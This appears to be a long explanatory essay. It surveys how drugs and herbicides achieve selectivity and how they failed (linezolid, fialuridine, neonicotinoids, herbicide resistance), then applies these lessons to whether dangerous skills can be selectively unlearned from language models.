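Doctors usually give trimethoprim with the sulfonamide sulfamethoxazole. The two drugs block different steps of the same pathway, and Hitchings reports that adding one can reduce the amount of the other needed to stop bacterial growth by as much as 10- or 20-fold. Human cells do not carry out the step that the sulfonamide blocks, so combining the drugs increases the effect on the patient much less than the effect on the bacteria.

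This approach fails if the two versions of the enzyme are too similar. Fernández-Villa and colleagues report that such similarity made drugs against the usual form of thymidylate synthase, the next enzyme in the pathway, too toxic to use as antibacterials.

### How maize and wheat survive herbicides

Wheat and maize are grasses, and so are some of their worst weeds, such as blackgrass in British wheat, so farmers often need to kill one grass without killing another. Brazier-Hicks, Franco-Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of Cytochrome P450s with Key Roles in Determining Herbicide Selectivity*, explain that the proteins herbicides attack are usually similar in crops and weeds, and equally sensitive. The crop survives because it breaks down the herbicide before the herbicide can do much damage.

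Plants detoxify herbicides in stages. Enzymes called cytochromes P450 usually start by adding oxygen to the herbicide or cutting off part of it. Other enzymes then attach another molecule, such as a sugar or glutathione, which is made of three amino acids. The enzymes that attach glutathione, called glutathione transferases, can act on some herbicides without the first step. Finally, transport proteins move the product to a part of the cell where it can do no harm.

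Both crops and weeds have these enzymes. Maize has more than 260 P450 genes, and Brazier-Hicks and colleagues say that weeds appear to have a similar variety. The crop usually makes more of the enzymes. Under Albert's scheme this is a biochemical difference, although it affects distribution by leaving less herbicide to reach the target.

Only a few P450 enzymes seem to be responsible for most of the herbicide breakdown in maize. Brazier-Hicks and colleagues identified 18 P450s whose genes became more active when they treated maize cells with chemicals that protect the crop. They put these genes into yeast and tested whether the resulting enzymes could break down four herbicides. Most of the activity came from a single family, and two nearly identical enzymes, CYP81A9 and CYP81A16, were highly active against all four.

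Earlier genetic studies had linked the gene for CYP81A9 to maize's tolerance of seven classes of herbicide, so much of the crop's protection can depend on one gene. Small changes to the herbicide also matter. When Brazier-Hicks and colleagues compared related compounds, they found that replacing one small group of atoms with chlorine reduced the enzyme's activity about tenfold.

Chemists found most selective herbicides by spraying candidate compounds on crops and weeds and keeping the ones that harmed only the weeds. The research on individual enzymes mostly explains products farmers were already using.

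### Safeners

If the crop breaks down a herbicide too slowly, manufacturers can add a safener, a chemical that makes the crop produce more of its detoxifying enzymes. An ideal safener has no such effect on the weed. *Effects of fenclorim on rice physiology, gene transcription and pretilachlor detoxification ability* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2020) estimates that products combining a herbicide with a safener make up about 30% of the global herbicide market.

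Goldberg-Cavalleri, Franco-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Characterization of Cytochromes P450 Linked to Herbicide Detoxification and Selectivity*, tested this on wheat and blackgrass seedlings. The herbicide pinoxaden alone reduced the wheat's fresh weight by about 50% and its height by 40%. When they added the safener cloquintocet-mexyl, the wheat grew as well as untreated plants. Blackgrass was severely damaged with or without the safener.

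Chemical measurements supported the explanation, since wheat treated with the safener contained less pinoxaden and more of its first breakdown product. The safener also activated P450 genes in blackgrass, from five families compared with 13 in wheat. But it did not activate the gene for the enzyme that Goldberg-Cavalleri and colleagues found to dominate herbicide breakdown in blackgrass. Blackgrass populations that have evolved resistance make more of this enzyme even without a safener.

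The protection was also specific to the herbicide. The same safener did not protect wheat from chlorotoluron, which P450s also break down. A safener therefore has to suit both the crop and the herbicide.

Brazier-Hicks and colleagues directly tracked how maize seedlings break down the herbicide mesotrione by feeding them a radioactively labeled form of it. Mesotrione disappeared faster from plants treated with a safener, and faster with metcamifen than with benoxacor. Both safeners increased the main breakdown product, but only metcamifen increased two minor ones.

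Measurements by Hu and colleagues suggest that the safener fenclorim does not protect rice simply by keeping the herbicide pretilachlor out. For the first 24 hours, the shoots of treated seedlings contained similar amounts of herbicide with or without the safener. From 48 hours onwards, the amount fell much faster in the plants given the safener. Fenclorim also raised glutathione transferase activity in the shoots, by 56.5% when given alone and 44.3% when given with the herbicide.

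Pretilachlor reduced the rice's chlorophyll by 55.6%. Fenclorim prevented damage to cell membranes but did not restore the chlorophyll during the five-day experiment. Hu and colleagues suggest that chlorophyll may take longer to recover.

Safeners protect cereals but not broadleaf crops such as soybean, even though they activate detoxification genes in broadleaf plants too. Pingarron-Cardenas, Onkokesung and colleagues (2024), in *Selective herbicide safening in dicot plants*, found that in *Arabidopsis*, a small broadleaf plant, the safener isoxadifen-ethyl activated genes for glutathione transferases most strongly in the roots. Many herbicides act on the growing shoots, which extra enzymes in the roots do little to protect.

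When Pingarron-Cardenas and colleagues used flufenacet, a herbicide that acts on roots, the safener did protect the plants. Of the three transferases that responded most, AtGSTU7 was especially active against flufenacet, and mutant plants without it broke down much less of the herbicide. Activating detoxification therefore protects a plant only if an enzyme that can break down the herbicide is already in the tissue when the herbicide gets there.

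Researchers discovered safeners, like the herbicides they accompany, mainly through observation and screening. They can now identify many of the enzymes involved, but Hu and colleagues say the signals through which safeners activate the genes remain largely unclear.

### Herbicide-tolerant crops

Plant breeders and genetic engineers can create a difference between crops and weeds where none exists. Glyphosate, the most widely used herbicide, blocks EPSP synthase, an enzyme plants need to make three amino acids. Animals lack this enzyme and get those amino acids from food, but almost all plants have it, so glyphosate kills ordinary crops as well as weeds.

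Researchers at Monsanto found a soil bacterium, *Agrobacterium* strain CP4, with a version of the enzyme that glyphosate barely affects. They transferred the gene for this enzyme to soybeans, and farmers began planting the modified crop commercially in 1996. When a farmer sprays the field, glyphosate blocks the soybean's own enzyme, but the bacterial enzyme keeps making the amino acids.

Other crops tolerate a different herbicide, glufosinate, because they carry a bacterial gene for an enzyme that inactivates it. Like maize treated with mesotrione, these crops survive by breaking down or altering the herbicide. The glyphosate-tolerant soybean is more like a patient taking trimethoprim, since both have a version of the target that the chemical binds poorly.

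Herbicide-tolerant crops are the clearest example in agriculture of selectivity designed from a known mechanism. The researchers knew which enzyme glyphosate blocked, but they still had to search natural bacteria for a version it did not block. Only plants that carry the new gene are protected, so spray that drifts into the next field will kill an unmodified crop there, as well as any wild plants it reaches. The approach also requires permission and the means to alter the organism being protected, which is practical for a soybean but not for a hospital patient.

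### Lolamicin

Antibiotics that spare the patient's cells can still kill harmless bacteria in the gut. This can allow *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, to multiply. Gut bacteria are harder to spare than human cells because they have much more in common with the bacteria that cause disease.

Lolamicin is an experimental antibiotic that acts on gram-negative bacteria, which have both an inner and an outer membrane. Muñoz, Hergenrother and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. These bacteria use a group of proteins called the Lol system to carry lipoproteins (proteins with fatty chains attached) from the inner membrane to the outer one. If the system stops, the bacterium cannot maintain its outer membrane, and undelivered lipoproteins can build up to toxic levels.

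Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* that the team chose the Lol system as its target because gram-negative bacteria cannot survive without it, and because its proteins differ substantially between dangerous species and the harmless ones in the gut.

In earlier screening, the drug company AstraZeneca had found compounds that blocked the Lol system in *E. coli*, but they worked poorly against bacteria with intact defences. Muñoz and colleagues combined features of two types of compound and tested variations until they arrived at lolamicin. They designed the selectivity by choosing the target, then used the existing screening results to find a drug for it.

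Researchers discovered two other antibiotics that act on the same system, abaucin and enterololin, in the opposite order, finding the drug first and looking for its target afterwards. For abaucin, they tested a set of molecules on *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a hospital pathogen, and trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which other molecules would stop its growth. They used the model to search more than 6,500 molecules and chose abaucin from the nine candidates it produced. For enterololin, they screened about 11,000 molecules against a strain of *E. coli* associated with inflammatory bowel disease. They looked for both drugs' targets partly by growing resistant bacteria and finding the mutated genes.

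Gartrell and colleagues compare the concentration of each drug needed to stop bacterial growth. The table gives their figures, in micrograms per millilitre, for bacteria with normal defences. Lower figures mean a stronger effect.

| Drug | *E. coli* | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | *A. baumannii* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abaucin | More than 128 | Not tested | 2 |
| Enterololin | 32 | 16 | More than 128 |
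| Lolamicin | 2 | 1 to 4 | More than 128 |

*E. coli* and *K. pneumoniae* have very similar Lol proteins, and lolamicin affects both. *A. baumannii* has a differently built version, which may explain why it responds to abaucin instead, although researchers do not yet know the exact structure of that version.

According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *New antibiotic kills pathogenic bacteria, spares healthy gut microbes*, lolamicin given by mouth saved all of the mice with drug-resistant blood infections and 70% of those with pneumonia. The researchers gave healthy mice lolamicin, amoxicillin or clindamycin and monitored their gut bacteria. Amoxicillin and clindamycin greatly reduced several beneficial groups, while lolamicin caused no drastic changes during three days of treatment or the 28 days that followed. When exposed to *C. difficile*, mice treated with lolamicin had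 little growth of the bacterium.

These experiments do not show that lolamicin is safe or equally selective in people. The university says researchers still need to do detailed toxicology studies, test more strains and find out how quickly bacteria become resistant. The Scientist's *An Antibiotic That Distinguishes Friend from Foe* reports an estimate that such a compound could not reach patients for at least eight years.

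Lolamicin's effect also depends on a bacterium's Lol system, not on whether the bacterium causes disease. It stops the growth of ordinary laboratory strains of *E. coli*, which are harmless, because they have the same target as the dangerous strains. Gartrell and colleagues make a similar point about enterololin, which seems to affect the species with similar Lol proteins, whichever family they belong to. The gut bacteria in the mice survived because most either lack the Lol system or have a sufficiently different one. A harmless species with a closely matching version would be at risk.

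### Antivirulence drugs

Antivirulence drugs block the means by which a bacterium causes disease but leave the bacterium alive. These means, called virulence factors, include toxins and the structures bacteria use to attach to the body's tissues.

Antitoxins, which are antibodies against bacterial toxins, are the oldest example. Doctors used them before antibiotics existed. A modern version, bezlotoxumab, attaches to a toxin made by *C. difficile* and stops it from damaging the gut, but does not kill *C. difficile* or any other gut bacteria. The United States Food and Drug Administration approved it in October 2016 to reduce the chance of the infection returning in high-risk patients.

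Other drugs in development aim to stop bacteria from attaching to tissue. Many species attach with pili, hair-like fibres on their surface, and compounds called pilicides interfere with the proteins that assemble these fibres. *Staphylococcus aureus* uses an enzyme called sortase A to anchor several of its attachment proteins to its cell wall, so blocking this one enzyme could disable them all. Researchers have tested sortase inhibitors in animals.

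This work depends on knowing how a bacterium causes harm, so researchers generally choose a virulence factor first and then design or search for something that blocks it. A conventional screen, which looks for compounds that stop bacteria from growing, would miss most antivirulence drugs because they do not affect growth.

Leaving the bacteria alive may also slow the spread of resistance. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, whereas a drug that does not affect survival should give resistant bacteria less of an advantage. Resistant bacteria may still have some advantage, because some virulence factors help bacteria survive in the body. For example, *S. aureus* mutants that lack wall teichoic acids are much less able to establish an infection. Antivirulence drugs also leave the patient with an infection to clear, so doctors give bezlotoxumab with an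 antibiotic that kills *C. difficile*.

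## How selective drugs and pesticides have failed

Some drugs and pesticides that seemed selective have harmed organisms they should have spared, or stopped harming their targets. In several cases the target and the organism to be spared were more alike than the developers had assumed. In others the developers tested the wrong species, ended the tests too early or left a vulnerable organism out of the comparison. Better tests could have revealed some of these failures in advance, so these cases are relevant to deciding how to check a model after unlearning.

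### Linezolid and mitochondrial ribosomes

Many antibiotics attach to the bacterial ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. Most human ribosomes differ enough from bacterial ones that these drugs have little effect on them. But human cells also contain mitochondria, small compartments that produce most of the cell's energy. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago, and they still have their own ribosomes. Some antibiotics block these ribosomes too. Mitochondrial ribosomes make only 13 proteins, but the cell needs all of them to produce energy normally.

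The antibiotic linezolid stops bacteria from making proteins, but at concentrations that occur in patients' blood it also reduces protein production in mitochondria. Cells can rely for a while on proteins they have already made, so a two-week course usually does little harm. Longer treatment can reduce blood cell production and damage the nerves of the hands, feet and eyes. It can also cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of lactic acid, because cells with failing mitochondria release energy in a way that produces this acid.

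The problem became much more common when doctors used linezolid against drug-resistant tuberculosis, which takes months to treat. In the Nix-TB trial, published in 2020, 109 patients in South Africa took 1,200 milligrams a day with two other drugs, usually for six months. The treatment succeeded in 90% of them, but 81% developed nerve damage and 48% produced too few blood cells.

A second trial, ZeNix, compared doses of linezolid in 2022. Treatment succeeded in 93% of patients who took 1,200 milligrams for 26 weeks, and 38% had nerve damage. At 600 milligrams, it succeeded in 91%, and 24% had nerve damage. The share with too few blood cells fell from 22% to 2%. Linezolid is therefore somewhat selective, but the useful range of doses is narrow and depends on how long the treatment lasts.

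The similarity between the two kinds of ribosome also varies from person to person. Aminoglycosides, a group of antibiotics that includes gentamicin, bind to a site on the bacterial ribosome that normally differs in mitochondria. About 1 in 500 people in European populations have a single-letter change in their mitochondrial DNA that makes the site more like the bacterial one. A standard course of an aminoglycoside can leave them permanently deaf. Hospitals in Manchester have tested newborns for this variant with a device that gives a result in 26 minutes, so that doctors can give carriers a different antibiotic.

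The danger from linezolid was foreseeable. By the 1960s, researchers knew that chloramphenicol, an older antibiotic, blocked protein production in mitochondria. Testing linezolid for the same effect in human cells, at the concentrations patients would receive, would have shown that it acts on the same target in mitochondria as in bacteria. The early clinical trials, which lasted up to 28 days, were too short to show most of the nerve damage.

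### Fialuridine

Fialuridine was a candidate treatment for hepatitis B, a virus that infects the liver. It is a nucleoside analogue, a drug that resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. When the virus builds the drug into its DNA, it has trouble copying itself. Human cells also copy DNA, so the drug has to disrupt the virus at doses that do little harm to the patient.

Early results were good. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), written by an independent committee, describes a 1992 trial in which 24 patients took the drug for 28 days. Side effects were mild, and viral DNA fell by 70% to 95% in the three groups with the highest doses. The virus usually came back, so researchers at the US National Institutes of Health planned a longer trial.

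In *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (fiau)*, Mckenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995) describe a trial in which 15 patients were to receive the drug for 24 weeks, at randomly assigned doses of 0.10 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The researchers examined them every week or two. In the 13th week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and lactic acidosis, and the researchers stopped the trial. Seven patients had severe liver damage, which kept getting worse after they stopped taking the drug. Five of them died, and the other two survived after liver transplants. Three more patients had mild liver damage.

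All seven had taken fialuridine for more than two months. For the first eight weeks, patients reported only fairly mild side effects while the virus in their blood fell steeply. The total dose also seems to have mattered. According to *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014), patients whose livers failed had taken 551 to 1,753 milligrams in total, while five patients who had taken 200 milligrams or less showed no harm.

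Animal studies had not predicted any of this. The table combines figures from Xu and colleagues and from the Institute of Medicine. The last two rows describe experiments done after the trial.

| Animal | Daily dose (mg per kg) | Multiple of highest trial dose | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 12 | 90 days | No significant abnormality |
| Monkey | 25 | 100 | 30 days | No significant abnormality |
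| Mouse | 50 | 200 | 90 days | No significant abnormality |
| Rat | 500 | 2,000 | 30 days | No significant abnormality |
| Woodchuck | 1.5 | 6 | 28 days | Inconclusive |
| Rat | 510 | 2,040 | 10 weeks | All survived, with some liver changes |
| Woodchuck | 1.5 | 6 | 12 weeks | All died or had to be put down |

Woodchucks, large North American rodents, can carry a virus similar to hepatitis B. In the 28-day study, fat built up in the livers of two treated animals, but also in one given a placebo. In the 12-week study, every treated woodchuck died or had to be put down between 78 and 111 days after the first dose, whether or not it carried the virus. The Institute of Medicine notes that this dose was barely enough to act on the virus. Both the species and the length of the test therefore affected whether researchers could see the harm.

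The usual warning sign of liver damage was also ambiguous. Damaged liver cells release enzymes into the blood, but in hepatitis B these enzymes can also rise when the immune system is clearing the virus. In the 28-day trial, they rose in eight of the nine patients whose viral DNA disappeared, and the researchers took this as a sign of success. The Institute of Medicine reports that the researchers deliberately left enzyme levels out of the next trial's rules for reducing the dose, so that they would not stop treating patients who were improving. Including enzyme levels might not have helped much, because they rose only modestly in most of the patients whose livers later failed.

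Fialuridine probably caused the damage by entering the patients' mitochondria. Lai, Tse and Unadkat (2004), in *Mitochondrial Expression of the Human Equilibrative Nucleoside Transporter 1 (hENT1)*, suspected that it could not cross the mitochondrial membrane unaided. They gave dog kidney cells the gene for a human transporter, a protein that carries such molecules across membranes. The transporter appeared in the mitochondrial membrane and carried fialuridine through it. In mitochondria isolated from these cells, the drug reduced DNA production by about 70%. The researchers also found the transporter in mitochondria from human livers.

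Xu and colleagues cite evidence that mouse mitochondria lack this transporter, which could explain why mice tolerated enormous doses. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Woodchucks died as well as humans, and the review *Nucleoside Reverse Transcriptase Inhibitor (NRTI)-Induced Neuropathy and Mitochondrial Toxicity* reports little direct evidence linking transporters to the harm caused by nucleoside analogues in general.

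Mice with transplanted human liver cells provided better evidence that the human cells were vulnerable. Xu and colleagues gave 400 milligrams of the drug per kilogram a day to 15 mice whose livers were more than 90% human. By the third day all were lethargic and some had jaundice. One died, and they stopped the treatment on the fourth day. Ordinary mice of the same strain took this dose for 14 days without harm. In livers that contained both mouse and human cells, only the human areas were damaged. Even at 2.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, ten times the highest dose in the trial, blood tests showed liver damage within 14 days in the mice with human liver cells.

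People disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the deaths. Public Citizen (1993), an American consumer group, argued that there was already evidence of the danger. In early studies, one monkey had more than 30 times the normal level of a liver enzyme. In a trial run by the drug company Eli Lilly in March and April 1993, liver enzymes rose sharply in two of 16 healthy volunteers after one or two small doses. These volunteers did not have hepatitis, so a recovering liver could not explain the rise. Public Citizen also accused the company of failing to report one volunteer's case promptly.

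The Institute of Medicine disagreed. The two volunteers had no symptoms, their enzyme levels returned to normal, and patients in earlier trials had taken far larger doses without obvious harm. The Institute found no negligence and knew of no test available before the trial that would have predicted the outcome. But it acknowledged that, in retrospect, one patient's death four months after the 28-day trial was the first clearly caused by fialuridine. The researchers had suspected the drug at the time, so they stopped the later trial quickly.

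The volunteers' results warned of harm to the liver but gave little indication of how severe it would be. A 12-week woodchuck study would have given a much clearer warning, but woodchucks are hard to obtain and laboratories did not normally use them for toxicity tests. Comparing human and rat liver cells can also reveal the difference between species. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that fialuridine was toxic to human liver cells at about 5 micromolar, whereas rat liver cells tolerated more than 100. Such tests have to run long enough to detect fialuridine's effects, which can take weeks to appear.

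### Amphotericin B

Doctors have used amphotericin B against severe fungal infections since the late 1950s, even though it often damages the kidneys. The drug binds to ergosterol, a fatty molecule that fungi need in their cell membranes. Human membranes instead contain cholesterol, which has the same four-ring core but lacks two of ergosterol's double bonds and one of its methyl groups. Amphotericin B binds ergosterol more strongly, but it also binds some cholesterol, and *Lipid-Based Drug Delivery Systems as Emerging Tools to Overcome Antifungal Resistance* attributes the kidney damage to the cholesterol binding.

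For decades, the standard explanation was that amphotericin B killed fungi by forming pores in their membranes. *Natural Product-Inspired Antifungal Drugs Introduced for Human Use* describes evidence that clusters of the drug instead sit outside the membrane and draw ergosterol out of it like a sponge. The drug makes cells leak potassium at low concentrations but kills them only at higher ones, which is hard to explain if leakage is the main cause of death. *Semisynthetic Amides of Amphotericin B and Nystatin A1* says there is no consensus on exactly how the drug kills fungi.

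Changing where the drug goes can reduce the harm. Liposomal amphotericin B packages the drug in tiny fatty spheres, which release less of it to the kidneys, though the drug can still bind cholesterol. In a trial of 687 patients that Thomas Walsh and colleagues published in 1999, 19% of those who received this version had kidney damage, compared with 34% of those who received the ordinary drug. Treatment succeeded in about half of each group.

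Martin Burke's group at the University of Illinois tried to change the binding itself. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Maji, Soutar and colleagues showed that amphotericin B harms human kidney cells mainly by extracting cholesterol. They then compared detailed structures of the drug's clusters with and without sterols, the family that includes ergosterol and cholesterol. This led them to a version that no longer bound cholesterol and spared the kidneys. But it extracted ergosterol more slowly and was less effective against fungi.

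A second change to the molecule sped up the extraction of ergosterol without restoring the binding to cholesterol. The resulting drug, AM-2-19, was potent against hundreds of fungal strains and worked well in animals with severe infections. It spared the kidneys of mice and did little harm to human kidney cells in the laboratory. These results show that researchers could widen a very small difference once they understood which interaction caused the harm, but do not establish how safe the drug is for patients.

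*Semisynthetic Amides of Amphotericin B and Nystatin A1* supports the same general approach. It describes modified versions of amphotericin B and a related drug, nystatin, that were tested on artificial membranes. Versions that disrupted membranes containing ergosterol much more than those containing cholesterol generally had a better ratio of antifungal activity to toxicity. A comparison like this, together with tests on human kidney cells, would have shown the problem with amphotericin B before patients received it. Doctors would probably have used the drug anyway, because untreated infections were often fatal and there were few alternatives.

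### Herbicide resistance in blackgrass

Wheat survives many herbicides because it breaks them down faster than the weed blackgrass does. But some blackgrass plants break herbicides down faster than others, and these are more likely to survive spraying and produce seed. Over many generations, blackgrass can acquire much the same protection as wheat.

Goldberg-Cavalleri and colleagues report that herbicide-resistant blackgrass has become widespread in Britain over the past four decades. Together, the resistant populations tolerate every class of herbicide that farmers spray on growing wheat to control the weed. Some of this resistance comes from changes to the protein that a herbicide targets. The most troublesome kind involves many genes and includes faster detoxification, which can protect a plant from several classes of herbicide at once.

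Goldberg-Cavalleri and colleagues compared cells from a Rothamsted blackgrass population that had never been exposed to herbicides with cells from a resistant population from Peldon. Six hours after the researchers added the herbicide clodinafop-propargyl, the resistant cells contained considerably more of its breakdown products. Adding a safener increased these products in wheat cells but not in cells from either type of blackgrass.

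Resistance reduces selectivity even though the crop has not changed. If killing resistant blackgrass takes ten times as much herbicide, a selectivity index of 20 falls to 2. Farmers cannot simply spray more, because the higher dose may damage the wheat.

Researchers could have foreseen the general risk of resistance, since insects and bacteria had already evolved resistance to other chemicals. A test on one sensitive population would not have revealed it, because such a test measures only initial selectivity. To detect resistance, researchers would have had to spray several generations of the weed and test the survivors' seed, or keep testing seed from farmers' fields.

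### Safeners and ryegrass

Farmers control ryegrass, another major weed in cereal crops, with herbicides that block acetolactate synthase, an enzyme plants need to make certain amino acids. These herbicides would also damage the cereals, so manufacturers combine them with safeners, which protect the crop. For a long time, researchers assumed safeners had little effect on weeds and studied them mostly in crops.

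Duhoux, Pernin and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Herbicide Safeners Decrease Sensitivity to Herbicides Inhibiting Acetolactate-Synthase*. They examined about two dozen French ryegrass populations and chose three with different levels of resistance. They excluded populations whose resistance came from a change to the target enzyme because they wanted to study detoxification.

In the first experiment, which they ran twice, the researchers sprayed batches of 75 seedlings with a herbicide at the dose farmers use, either alone or with its safener, and counted the survivors four weeks later. Adding the safener cloquintocet-mexyl to the herbicide pyroxsulam raised survival in all three populations, by between 23.8 and 46.5 percentage points. In the most sensitive population, survival rose from zero to 23.8%.

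They also tested a mixture of two other herbicides, iodosulfuron and mesosulfuron, with the safener mefenpyr-diethyl. This safener raised survival less, by 5 to 24 points, and the increase was statistically significant in only two of the three populations.

Seedlings in the same population differ genetically, so the researchers next compared genetically identical plants. They split each of 72 mature plants into 16 clones and sprayed some with a herbicide alone and others with the herbicide and a safener. The safener cloquintocet-mexyl made 16 of 36 plants less sensitive to pyroxsulam. For three of these plants, the clones sprayed with the herbicide alone died, while those that also received the safener were fully resistant. Mefenpyr-diethyl made 4 of 36 plants less sensitive. Neither safener visibly increased any plant's sensitivity.

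Finally, Duhoux and colleagues measured the activity of 19 genes that are more active in resistant ryegrass. At least one of the safeners increased the activity of ten of them, including genes for P450 enzymes and for proteins that transport breakdown products. The safeners therefore probably sped up detoxification in the weed, as they do in wheat.

The experiments used only one dose of each herbicide and three populations chosen for their resistance, so they do not show how common the effect is in farmers' fields. Results for blackgrass vary. Cloquintocet-mexyl did not protect the sensitive Rothamsted plants from clodinafop-propargyl, but an earlier study that Duhoux and colleagues cite found that mefenpyr-diethyl made sensitive blackgrass less susceptible to another herbicide, fenoxaprop.

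Manufacturers could easily have found this failure by spraying several weed populations at a range of doses, with and without the safener. Duhoux and colleagues warn that repeated use might favour weeds that respond strongly to safeners, which would make the problem worse. They suggest applying the safener only to the crop. One way is to coat the seed before sowing, though this works only if the protection lasts until the farmer sprays the herbicide.

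### Neonicotinoids and bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that disrupt nicotinic acetylcholine receptors, proteins through which nerve cells receive signals. Mammals have these receptors too, but neonicotinoids bind the insect versions much more tightly. For imidacloprid, the first widely used neonicotinoid, the toxicologists Motohiro Tomizawa and John Casida reported a 565-fold difference in a 2005 review. Imidacloprid is highly selective by this measure, but the comparison leaves out bees, which are insects with receptors similar to those of the pests.

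Neonicotinoid insecticides vary widely in their toxicity to bees. Takao Iwasa and colleagues reported in 2004 that about 18 nanograms of imidacloprid per bee, applied to the body, killed half the honeybees tested, while thiacloprid took about 14,600 nanograms. Bees detoxify thiacloprid quickly with P450 enzymes, much as wheat detoxifies herbicides. This protection can fail when farmers combine products. In the same study, a fungicide that blocks these enzymes made thiacloprid more than 1,000 times as toxic to the bees but had little effect on imidacloprid's toxicity.

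Manufacturers often coat seeds with neonicotinoids, which reduces how much spray drifts onto flowers. But the plant absorbs the insecticide and carries it into its nectar and pollen, so bees can take in small amounts for weeks. A single-dose test on honeybees can show that the chemical is toxic but gives little information about the effects of this kind of exposure.

In a field experiment published in *Nature* in 2015, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues studied bees at 16 Swedish oilseed rape fields. Eight fields were grown from seed coated with the neonicotinoid clothianidin and a second insecticide, and eight from seed without insecticide. The treated fields had fewer wild bees, and bumblebee colonies beside them grew less. The red mason bee, a solitary species, began building brood cells at six of the eight untreated fields and none of the treated ones. Honeybee colonies showed no significant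 difference.

The danger to bees could have been predicted from their biology, and laboratory tests had shown that several neonicotinoids were highly toxic to honeybees. Finding the effects on wild bees required field tests on flowering crops with more than one bee species, because a honeybee colony has thousands of workers and can withstand losses that a solitary bee cannot. In 2013 the European Food Safety Authority recommended assessing the risks to bumblebees and solitary bees as well as honeybees. The European Union banned outdoor use of the neonicotinoids imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam in 2018.

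## Whether shared structure rules out selective removal

Linezolid harms patients because their mitochondria contain ribosomes much like those of bacteria. A language model could have a worse version of this problem, since a single network holds both the dangerous skill and the useful one. The argument that selective removal is impossible goes as follows:

1. The dangerous skill and the useful skill share structure inside the network.
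2. Removing shared structure harms both skills.
3. Therefore no method can remove the dangerous skill and spare the useful one.

Both premises are partly true. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the skills share and whether a method has to remove the shared part.

### What two skills can share

Two skills sometimes rely on the same facts. For example, vaccine design and pathogen enhancement both rely on knowing how a virus enters a cell. A model that loses this knowledge can help with neither, however precise the unlearning method is.

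Skills that rely on different facts can still share representations. In a progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, Filip Sondej and colleagues made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris. The model also unlearned that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. The effect was generally a little stronger for countries closer to France, and it barely carried over to languages written in other alphabets. They suggest that the model had mostly lost its understanding of the English word "capital" in this kind of sentence. The 75% comes from an informal test of one type of fact, so it is not a typical rate. They suspect that unlearning hazardous biology damages harmless biological concepts in the same way.

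A model may also lose a dangerous procedure but keep all the ordinary, useful facts that it could combine to work the procedure out again. Siddiqui and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a competence that a model gains from the forget set but that extends beyond the examples in it.

A better unlearning method could reduce the damage from shared representations, but it could not help where dangerous and useful skills depend on the same facts, because the developer has to choose between the two uses. It could prevent a model from recombining harmless pieces into a dangerous capability only by removing some of those pieces.

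### Entanglement and localization

Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations, pathways or weights. Localization describes where in the network a body of knowledge is stored. Knowledge of nerve agents could be well localized but highly entangled if it occupies a small group of weights that the model also uses for general chemistry. It could also be spread across every layer along directions that no other subject uses, making it poorly localized but hardly entangled.

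Knowing which weights hold information makes it easier to remove. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni and Rousset (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters to store personal details of invented people in weights chosen in advance. This let them check whether unlearning methods changed the weights that held the details. The leading methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and the details could resurface. A simple method directed at the correct weights erased the details thoroughly.

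Invented personal details have few connections to anything else a model has learned. Virology overlaps with immunology, so a developer could find exactly the weights that encode virology and still damage the model's knowledge of immunology by changing them.

### How much the skills share

Dual-use skills overlap to varying degrees. Ronchetti measured how much of a network's capacity harmless dual-use questions take up in four open-weight models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the layers that Ronchetti's method edits, a subspace with an average of 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the variation in activations, leaving 92% of the dimensions available for changes that would hardly affect how the models handle those questions. With a stricter threshold of 99% and more questions, between 27% and 73% of the dimensions remained available.

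Spare dimensions are useful only if the dangerous skill depends on them. If harmful requests produce activations in much the same subspace as harmless ones, changes outside that subspace will achieve little. Ronchetti's results suggest that this overlap varies between models. One version of the method reduced Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, but reduced Gemma-3-4B's only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both models still answered all the matched harmless questions correctly.

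Overlap may also vary with depth. Ronchetti argues that a network's early and middle layers build general concepts that harmful and harmless requests both need, and that the two diverge mainly in the later layers, so the method edits only the last quarter of the attention layers.

How well a concept's harmful and benign uses separate depends on more than the subject matter. Kale and Harris ranked concepts by how well unlearning separated the two. Automation was among the top three for three of the four methods on a Qwen model, and among the bottom three for all four on a Llama model. The separation score measures overlap only indirectly, but automation should have ranked poorly on both models if its two uses were inherently inseparable.

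Dangerous and useful capabilities may overlap less in more capable models. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method for erasing attributes such as demographic traits from a model's representations. The method preserved more useful information in more capable models, whose representations kept different kinds of content more separate. A demographic trait is much simpler than a skill such as virology, so the result may not hold for removing skills.

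### Whether removal has to touch the shared part

The second premise is true of any method that removes the shared structure, but a method may be able to act on something else. Wheat and blackgrass have very similar versions of the proteins that herbicides target, yet wheat survives many herbicides because it breaks them down faster. This one difference outside the target proteins is enough to make those herbicides selective. The equivalent in a network would be anything that the dangerous skill depends on and the useful one does not.

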